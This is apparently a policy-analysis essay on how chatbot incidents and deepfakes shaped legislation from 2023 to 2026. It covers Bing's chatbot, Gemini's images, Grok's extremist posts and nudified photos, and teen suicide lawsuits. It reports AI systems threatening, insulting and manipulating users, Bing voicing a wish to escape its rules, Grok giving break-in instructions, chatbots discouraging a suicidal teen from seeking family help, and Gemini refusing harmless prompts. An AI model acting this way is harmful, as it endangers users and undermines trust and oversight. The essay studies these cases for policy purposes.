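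The best-known account came from the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who talked to the chatbot for two hours on February 14. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose describes asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot answered that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. In reply to a later question, it wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. The chatbot then said it loved Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

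The chatbot also threatened and insulted other testers. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, it told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. It called Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its instructions, a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". GBH (2023) recounted that it also called an Associated Press reporter short and ugly and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

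In a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering. It also said that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person asking, and that most users would never run into this. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But months earlier, before the launch, a previous version had sent similar messages to a user in India, Fortune (2023) reported.

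Judging from the dates of the main stories, heavy coverage of Bing's chatbot lasted about two and a half weeks. Pringle (2023) reported users' complaints on February 14 in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, and public radio was still explaining the story on March 2. The programmer Simon Willison had collected the strangest examples on a page that drew over a million visitors. By February 24, he was already looking back on "a wild couple of weeks" in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). Microsoft had by then limited the length of conversations.

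The episode led some journalists to take loss of control more seriously. Roose had thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He now worried that the models would learn to persuade people to do harm, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves. TIME gave much of its article to Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, who called the chatbot "a warning shot" and expected systems like it to become "existentially dangerous". The conservative magazine The American Spectator, in *Bing’s New AI Assistant Went Rogue*, raised the hope of a "Sputnik moment" that would bring more people into AI safety, a field it put at only 400 people worldwide.

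Leahy already ran a company devoted to the problem, so Bing did more to bring him an audience than to change his mind. Von Hagen thought public attitudes had changed. He told TIME that people used to assume anyone who warned about AI had read too much science fiction, but now the danger was in a consumer product.

Gary Marcus is a better example of a researcher who changed course, because he moved into policy after Bing misbehaved. His case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023 rested on the dangers of current systems, which he described as "bulls in a china shop: powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". He suggested that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away. One product that frightened him was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a language model internet access and the ability to write code. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for security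 problems before release.

Evidence that Bing influenced legislators is much weaker. At that hearing, senators who had tried chatbots mostly talked about ChatGPT. The pause letter appeared six weeks after Roose's column, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in between, so the timing isn't evidence that Bing prompted the letter. Bing increased attention to catastrophic risk in parts of the press for a few weeks, and any effect on Congress was probably indirect, through people like Marcus.

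### Gemini's false history

Google added an image generator to Gemini in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and complaining that the tool seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral in the week of February 19, and Google stopped the tool from generating people that Thursday.

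Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnicity, but it had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. NPR (2024) reported on February 28 that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches. The main news stories appeared within about ten days of each other.

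Raghavan described a model that did things its makers had not intended, similar to what had alarmed people about Bing. But the public argument was about Google's politics. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* noted that some critics saw a "pro-diversity bias" in the company's culture, while others saw an honest attempt at variety that had gone wrong.

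### The 2025 order on "woke" AI

The complaint about bias became federal policy seventeen months later. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order plainly refers to Gemini, although it does not name Google. It says that "one major AI model" drew Vikings, the Pope and America's founders with the wrong race or sex, and that "another AI model" refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. Fox Business had attributed that refusal to Gemini as well, so the two models may be the same product.

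Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which covers historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance. After that, new contracts had to let agencies charge a vendor the cost of removing its model if the vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem.

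These rules are milder than the rhetoric around them. Trump condemned "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" at the signing, according to People of Color in Tech's *Trump Issues Executive Orders Banning ‘Woke’ AI Models* (2025). But a vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) or similar documents. The order also does not regulate the private market and allows exceptions for national security systems. The rules could still influence products the government never buys. The technologist Neil Sahota told Allyn (2025) that companies might have to respond because hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts could be at stake, even though nobody could say whether a statement about measles vaccination now counts as political.

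Officials cited the episode, which is evidence that many supposed focusing events lack. But the images probably did not cause the order by themselves. Trump had already revoked a sixty-year-old order against discrimination by federal contractors, as part of a wider campaign against diversity programmes. The drafters also built on his 2020 order about trustworthy AI in government. A policy and a legal route to it were already available, and the change of president opened the policy window.

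The images supplied an example that anyone could picture. In a post reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, the conservative activist Christopher Rufo described the order as a refusal to buy AI that defaults to "black George Washington".

The order mentions catastrophe only as rhetoric. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI" and criticizes a model that rejected "misgendering" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of this put catastrophic risk on the agenda. It also isn't evidence that attention to that risk fell, since an order about purchasing takes up little of Congress's time.

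### Grok's praise of Hitler

On July 4, 2025, nineteen days before the order, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". xAI updated the chatbot again that weekend, instructing it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked for help breaking into another user's home, Grok gave instructions that included preparations for rape. Tech2Geek reported that Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting the country's president.

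xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, which it called independent of the underlying language model, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported. The company had tested Grok's instructions by removing or changing parts of them, and identified three that had done the damage. Willison (2025) reproduces them. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In extremist threads, it therefore wrote like an extremist. This is much the same fault that Microsoft had found in Bing, except that xAI had asked for the imitation.

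The first response in Congress was a July 11 letter in which twenty House members, all but one of them Democrats, asked Musk what he had done. The letter, which Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (2025), quotes posts in which Grok attributed its new behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks". A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but xAI's explanation partly supports this one, because people at the company had written or approved the line about political correctness.

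Ten days later, fourteen senators and two House members sent a second letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They asked what safety tests xAI ran before updating Grok and whether those tests had shown any warning signs. They also noted that in May Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had then blamed an "unauthorized modification".

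People worried about catastrophic risk also want AI companies to test models before release, so the second letter might have led to wider questions. But its signatories kept to antisemitism and hate speech, and neither group asked about loss of control or mass casualties. Some AI researchers did use the episode to criticise how xAI worked. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025), people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories called xAI's culture "reckless".

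The letters helped keep the story in the news for about two weeks. They asked for answers and proposed no legislation. Axios covered the second letter on July 22 in *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* (2025). In its August reply to the House members, xAI attributed the posts to "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported.

The posts also did not stop the government from doing business with the company. Within days, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok, and a group of Jewish House Democrats protested, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025).

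### Who decides what a failure illustrates

The July 23 order cited pictures from early 2024 as evidence that chatbots had an ideological bias. It did not mention Grok, which had called itself MechaHitler fifteen days earlier. The order's examples may have been final before July 8. Still, Grok's posts broke any ordinary standard of neutrality, and the omission suggests how much an event's meaning depends on who uses it.

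Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that events involving technology in general shape opinion through a public negotiation over their meaning, in which pundits, companies and other interested groups take part. An AI safety researcher could have presented all three chatbots as systems that went further than their makers' instructions intended. Microsoft's model copied its users' moods, Google's applied a rule about variety to images of the Third Reich, and xAI's responded to an instruction to be blunt by praising Hitler.

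Being first to interpret an incident was not enough to change policy. Within about ten days of Bing's release, journalists and safety researchers had presented its behavior as a problem of controlling AI, but they mostly proposed more research. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed that March had little support in the Senate. Grok's critics agreed on who was to blame, but most of them belonged to the minority party, and they had sent questions rather than introduced a bill. Gemini's critics had a remedy and, from January 2025, a president who could order it without Congress.

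The facts of an episode also limit how it can be interpreted. It would have been hard to present Bing's declarations of love as a story about diversity policy. And because these three episodes were chosen for their fame, they cannot show how often a ready solution determines which interpretation prevails.

### Whether a foolish chatbot makes catastrophe seem less likely

These episodes may also have made warnings of catastrophe harder to believe, because they made AI look ridiculous. Bing's chatbot filled its threats with emojis, got the year wrong, and broke off from wooing Roose to give advice on buying a rake. A machine that can't get the year right seems an unlikely threat to humanity. TIME's editors evidently expected some amusement, since they wrote in their headline that the chatbot's behavior was no laughing matter.

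A chatbot's silly mistake is reassuring if danger comes from capability, but it is a bad sign if danger comes from companies releasing systems they can't control, and a worse one as the systems improve. Roose knew that Bing could not carry out any of the harmful acts it described and was frightened anyway. Marcus took a position in between. He expected human-level AI to take decades, but argued that the unreliability of chatbots called for strict oversight now.

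The evidence from these three episodes doesn't show which reaction was more common. Journalists quoted people who said something striking, and no one recorded the readers who laughed and moved on. Even a change in the tone of online discussion would be hard to interpret, because the debate about ChatGPT became more critical mainly when new people joined it.

Researchers could better measure an episode's effect by surveying the same people before and after it, with separate questions about how capable AI is, how well companies control it and how likely a catastrophe is. They could also run an experiment in which some people see Bing's threats, others see an ordinary factual error and a third group sees neither, then ask everyone the same questions. If the threats lowered both people's estimates of AI's capability and their fear of catastrophe, that would support the view that people find AI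 less threatening when a chatbot looks foolish.

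## Deepfakes and the laws that followed them

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people, have led to many changes in the law, while the misbehaving chatbots embarrassed their makers but led to few. In January 2024, a phone call in President Biden's cloned voice and a set of fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift became national news in the United States within a few days of each other. Around New Year 2026, users of X got Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed, and authorities on both sides of the Atlantic responded within days.

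### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a deepfake of Biden's voice told them to stay home. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned it, later said he wanted to provoke regulation of AI.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, responded in 18 days. On February 8, it announced that calls with AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (FCC, 2024). The commissioners had voted six days earlier, according to the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

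The FCC could move so fast because it already had a law to apply and an open inquiry. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the commission's inquiry into AI and robocalls to November 15, 2023, two months before the fake Biden call. Twenty-six state attorneys general had sent comments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) suggests that the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, was responding to those comments as well as to the New Hampshire call when she proposed the ruling on January 31.

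The FCC's ruling allows AI voices in robocalls if the caller follows the rules for recorded messages, which generally means getting consent first. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the FCC overstated the change when its headline said it had made these voices illegal. The ruling lets the FCC fine violators, and victims and state attorneys general can sue, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The ruling has carried less legal weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that district courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 act. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

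State legislatures acted more slowly but did more. Five states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and about twenty had them by the end of that year. Texas and California had passed the first in 2019, so legislators elsewhere had models to copy. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two deepfake laws that California had passed in 2024, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

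### Taylor Swift and the schoolgirls

The Swift images spread on X a few days after the robocall. One post drew tens of millions of views before X removed it, and X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Less than a week later, on January 30, 2024, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the DEFIANCE Act. Senators Graham, Hawley and Klobuchar were among its supporters.

The current version of the bill, described in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, would let victims sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares a sexually explicit deepfake of them without their consent, or who requests and receives one. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue. Congress had already created a right to sue over real intimate images in 2022. The bill expands that right, which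 helps explain how senators could produce it in a week.

Many people were victims before Swift. In October 2023, students at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, used AI to make nude pictures of girls in their classes. One of the girls in Aledo, Elliston Berry, was 14. Her mother spent months asking Snapchat to take the pictures down and succeeded only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, stepped in. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024.

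The celebrity's case led to a bill within days and the schoolgirls' case took months, but the schoolgirls' bill became law. The Senate passed the celebrity's bill, the DEFIANCE Act, in July 2024, and the House let it lapse. The schoolgirls' bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed the House by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, in what Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, call "a resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation". Melania Trump also backed the bill and invited teenage victims to the Capitol to speak for it.

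The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a complaint system. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), platforms have had to remove an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request since May 19, 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

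Berry had a senator's help and a mother who persisted. Most girls in her position have neither, and the images usually circulate in private messages among a few hundred teenagers, where no reporter sees them. Such cases don't meet Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, because the public and policymakers don't learn of the harm at about the same time and the cases have become too common to count as rare. Congress heard about them through testimony, months after they happened and mostly after a celebrity had made the subject familiar.

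### Grok's pictures of real people

In December 2025, Musk's company opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users. By the end of the month, people were posting photographs of women and children on X and telling Grok to undress them. Grok posted the images it made as public replies to these requests.

A study by the research group AI Forensics, reported by Computer Weekly, examined 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1. People wore "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

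French authorities acted first. Two members of parliament contacted the Paris prosecutor on January 2, and the prosecutor added the deepfakes to an existing investigation of X, as itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reported the same day. The offence already existed and carried up to two years in prison. Police searched X's Paris office on February 3, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk ignored a summons for April 20, and investigating judges took over the case in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation.

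Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and gave it four days to reply, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). It opened a formal investigation on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images, but continued its investigation. By October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside for now the questions about protecting children from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as open on October 14, with no provisional findings. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

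The case also exposed a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom investigate what people share on X but does not cover what the separate Grok service generates for a single user, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, 2026, eleven months after the images appeared.

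The Senate acted quickly, but other American authorities were slow to respond. On January 13, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which had been in committee since Durbin reintroduced it on May 21, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) attributed the vote to the "widening uproar" over Grok.

The House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol to support the bill in January and again on November 17, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that if the Speaker does not schedule a vote before Congress adjourns, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

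Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, under consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as writing that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The company replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had tightened protections promptly. Even with those protections, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

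### Why deepfakes moved legislators

The Swift and Grok cases come close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Both were sudden and public, and both harmed identifiable people. They fit the rarity condition less well because sexual deepfakes had been common for years, although it was rare for a victim to be as famous as Swift or for a mainstream product to make the images on request.

Lawmakers and officials also had existing laws, plans or investigations to extend. The FCC had the 1991 act, Durbin had the 2022 right to sue, and the French prosecutor had an existing offence and an open investigation. The British government had announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification apps (software that removes the clothes from a photograph), and a crime bill that could include the ban was already before Parliament when the Grok story broke. In a statement reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom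 launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to put the ban in that bill and said that ministers were weeks from bringing into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. In the US, senators had circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness, in October 2023, before the robocall and the Swift images. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it only in June 2026, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported.

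These remedies cost the government little because they require no new agency, and most of the cost falls on offenders or on platforms that already have staff to remove posts. Legislators don't publicly defend making nude pictures of children, so members of both parties can vote for a ban without upsetting their supporters. The limited opposition came from civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that people would abuse the 48-hour rule to take down lawful speech.

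The events should not get too much credit, though. The Senate had already passed the DEFIANCE Act once, eighteen months before Grok, and would probably have done so again. Grok seems to have affected only the week in which it did. The House has not acted since then, which shows how little a public outcry can do at the second of the two stages Signé describes, when a proposal on the agenda still has to get past whoever controls the calendar.

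### Hardly a word about frontier models

The main measures apply regardless of how powerful the AI is. The FCC's ruling covers any synthetic voice, the TAKE IT DOWN Act any intimate image, and the DEFIANCE Act any explicit deepfake, whether the software used was the newest model or a free app from 2022. A law that defines an offence by its result doesn't need to mention training runs, dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

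Officials did not raise these subjects in their announcements either. Rosenworcel talked about callers who extort families, imitate celebrities and misinform voters. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, talked about the exploitation of children. Kendall's threat to support blocking Grok in Britain if it broke British law was a response to images of women and children.

Citing internal documents, Vergnolle writes that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok supposedly had two or three members for most of 2025. That could have raised a wider question about catastrophic risk, since xAI was training some of the most capable models in the world. But when Vergnolle lists what else is at stake if the Commission fails to act, the examples are disinformation and addictive design.

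Deepfakes also seem to have taken little time away from catastrophic risk. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in a single day by unanimous consent, a procedure that uses almost none of the scarce floor time for which issues compete. According to wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the proceeding fills five pages of the *Congressional Record*, including the bill's text.

Some senators worked on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Hawley supported the first DEFIANCE Act and Blumenthal the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and in September 2025 the two introduced a bill to require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to federal testing, including for loss of control. But they had proposed licensing such models in 2023, before the robocall or the Swift images, so those deepfakes cannot have prompted their interest. Attention to catastrophic risk appears to have changed little.

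### Whether a narrow law releases pressure for a wider one

A narrow law could still make a broader one less likely to pass by satisfying the demand for action. Politicians who have banned something can tell voters that they dealt with AI, reporters turn to other stories, and the campaigners who represent the most sympathetic victims stop pressing for more. Unlike displacement on a crowded agenda, this loss of attention happens partly because officials have acted.

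The most suggestive example is from the European Union. On November 19, 2025, about five weeks before the Grok images spread, the European Commission proposed a package to simplify its digital laws. Part of it would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, beyond their planned start in August 2026. The European Parliament added a ban on nudification tools to the same legislation. Parliament's first vote on it, on March 26, 2026, was 569 to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

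The final law prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has built in adequate safeguards. It also postpones the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by the EU's separate product-safety laws. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of the two members who led the work, boasted in a single statement of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and of banning abuse material (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

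The ban can't have caused the delay, which the Commission had already proposed, but it may have made the delay easier to vote for. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led the work with Kokalari, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" when negotiators reached a deal in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. But support for the package fell to 423 votes at the final stage, with 174 abstentions. The delay mostly affected rules about present harms, and the duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the ones aimed partly at catastrophe, stayed in force.

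California comes closer to a direct test of whether passing deepfake laws relieves pressure for broader AI regulation. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed a set of laws on election and sexual deepfakes. Less than two weeks later he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, and his office pointed to 17 other AI bills he had signed in the previous month. This sequence is consistent with that effect. But Newsom's stated objection was to the bill's design, and a year later he signed a milder law on the same subject, so any relief was temporary.

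Senators who supported narrow laws against deepfakes disagreed over whether states should keep their power to regulate AI. Cruz, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, also championed a federal ban on state AI laws. The Senate defeated the ban in July 2025, partly because Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers. Her defense of that narrow law helped preserve the states' broader power to regulate AI, including frontier models.

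Most people who were angry about the Swift or Grok images were not asking for limits on frontier models, so a deepfake law could do little to relieve pressure for such limits. They did have reason to ask for duties on the companies that build image generators. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish such images and platforms that fail to remove them, but it does not require developers to stop their software from making them. When Grok began digitally undressing people in images seven months after Trump signed the act, no federal law directly addressed a developer's failure to prevent this. Virginia and Oregon are therefore suing under statutes written for ordinary consumer products.

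## Teenage suicides and chatbot safety, 2024 to 2026

Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots sued the companies that built the software, whereas most deepfake laws punish the people who make or share images. Two of the senators who took up the parents' cause, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also wrote a bill to test the most advanced AI models for loss of control. If alarm about a present harm raises attention to catastrophic risk, the effect should be visible in this case.

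### Two deaths and what the families allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to AI-generated characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before they started the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

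In testimony to senators in September 2025, Garcia alleged that the chatbots had engaged her son in sexual role play and had posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, they never told him to get help from a person. The company marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. It argued in court that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' messages, which the judge had so far rejected.

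Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. They sued OpenAI on August 26 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). His father, Matthew Raine, told senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had, and had discouraged him from letting his family see he was in danger. ChatGPT also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but the conversations continued. Matthew Raine accused OpenAI of cutting months of safety testing on the model, GPT-4o, to one week to beat its competitors to market.

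OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused the death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) mentions that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. Politicians responded before a court had ruled on the question of cause.

### Why the lawsuits were the events

The lawsuits, but not the deaths, meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. Setzer's mother sued about eight months after his death, and Raine's parents sued more than four months after his. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in 2023, but her parents learned only in 2025 that she had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot. They sued on September 16 that year, the day of the Senate hearing.

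The delay occurs because conversations with a chatbot are stored on the user's phone and the company's servers, and nobody else knows to look for them. When the Raines got into their son's phone, they expected to find bullying or a dare that had gone wrong. Garcia had still not read her son's last messages a year and a half after his death, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

A lawsuit makes part of that record public, names a defendant and offers an explanation of what went wrong. The family's lawyers also choose when to file it, much as OpenAI chose when to launch ChatGPT. In the Raine case, unlike at the launch, the company's critics spoke first. OpenAI published a blog post about improving its safeguards on the day the family sued.

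Companies can use arbitration to keep such cases private. A Texas mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said that Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Her son was by then living in a residential treatment centre after repeatedly harming himself.

### The hearing of September 16, 2025

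On September 11, five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they build, test and make money from chatbots that act as companions. The companies included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Such orders collect information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime then heard testimony from Garcia, Raine and Jane Doe. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls it US lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's online safety, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had invited company executives, but none came. OpenAI's Sam Altman published an essay that morning on how ChatGPT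 would treat teenagers.

The senators mostly arrived with remedies they already favoured, as in Kingdon's account, in which solutions exist before the problems they are attached to. Dick Durbin wanted to let victims sue AI companies, and Hawley had introduced a bill with a similar aim. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn had spent three years on the Kids Online Safety Act. It would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect children, and the Senate had passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. Prinstein had warned the full committee about social media in 2023.

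None of the seven senators or five witnesses at the 102-minute hearing raised loss of control, human extinction or the testing of frontier models. Prinstein did call the spread of chatbot companions "a crisis for our species", but he meant that children no longer learn to form friendships.

Testing before release came up several times, however, and people worried about catastrophic risk also want it. Jane Doe asked for "safety testing and third-party certification" of AI products. When Katie Britt of Alabama asked each witness for the one change they most wanted, both mothers began with companies that release products before testing them properly. Nobody went from discussing a child's suicide to discussing licences for powerful AI systems, as Lindsey Graham had in 2023. Blumenthal came closest when he mentioned the broad AI framework he and Hawley had written, but he then said that the harm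 the parents described "demands action on its own as a separate issue".

### New rules, stalled bills and settlements

California acted first. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after Garcia's suit and before Adam Raine's death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in California have had to tell users who might otherwise be misled that they are talking to software, and to follow a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots.

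Hawley demanded documents from five companies two days after the hearing. On October 28, he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act with bereaved parents beside them. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also criminalize offering chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. On October 29, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18 (Roll Call, 2025).

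The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups object to the bill's language as too broad. Two more bipartisan pairs of senators introduced chatbot bills that summer.

On June 29 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, but it leaves out the duty of care at the centre of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. A Senate committee advanced its own bills in August. Several senators had called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation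 Clears Panel*. The disagreement between the chambers left the states to go ahead without a federal standard.

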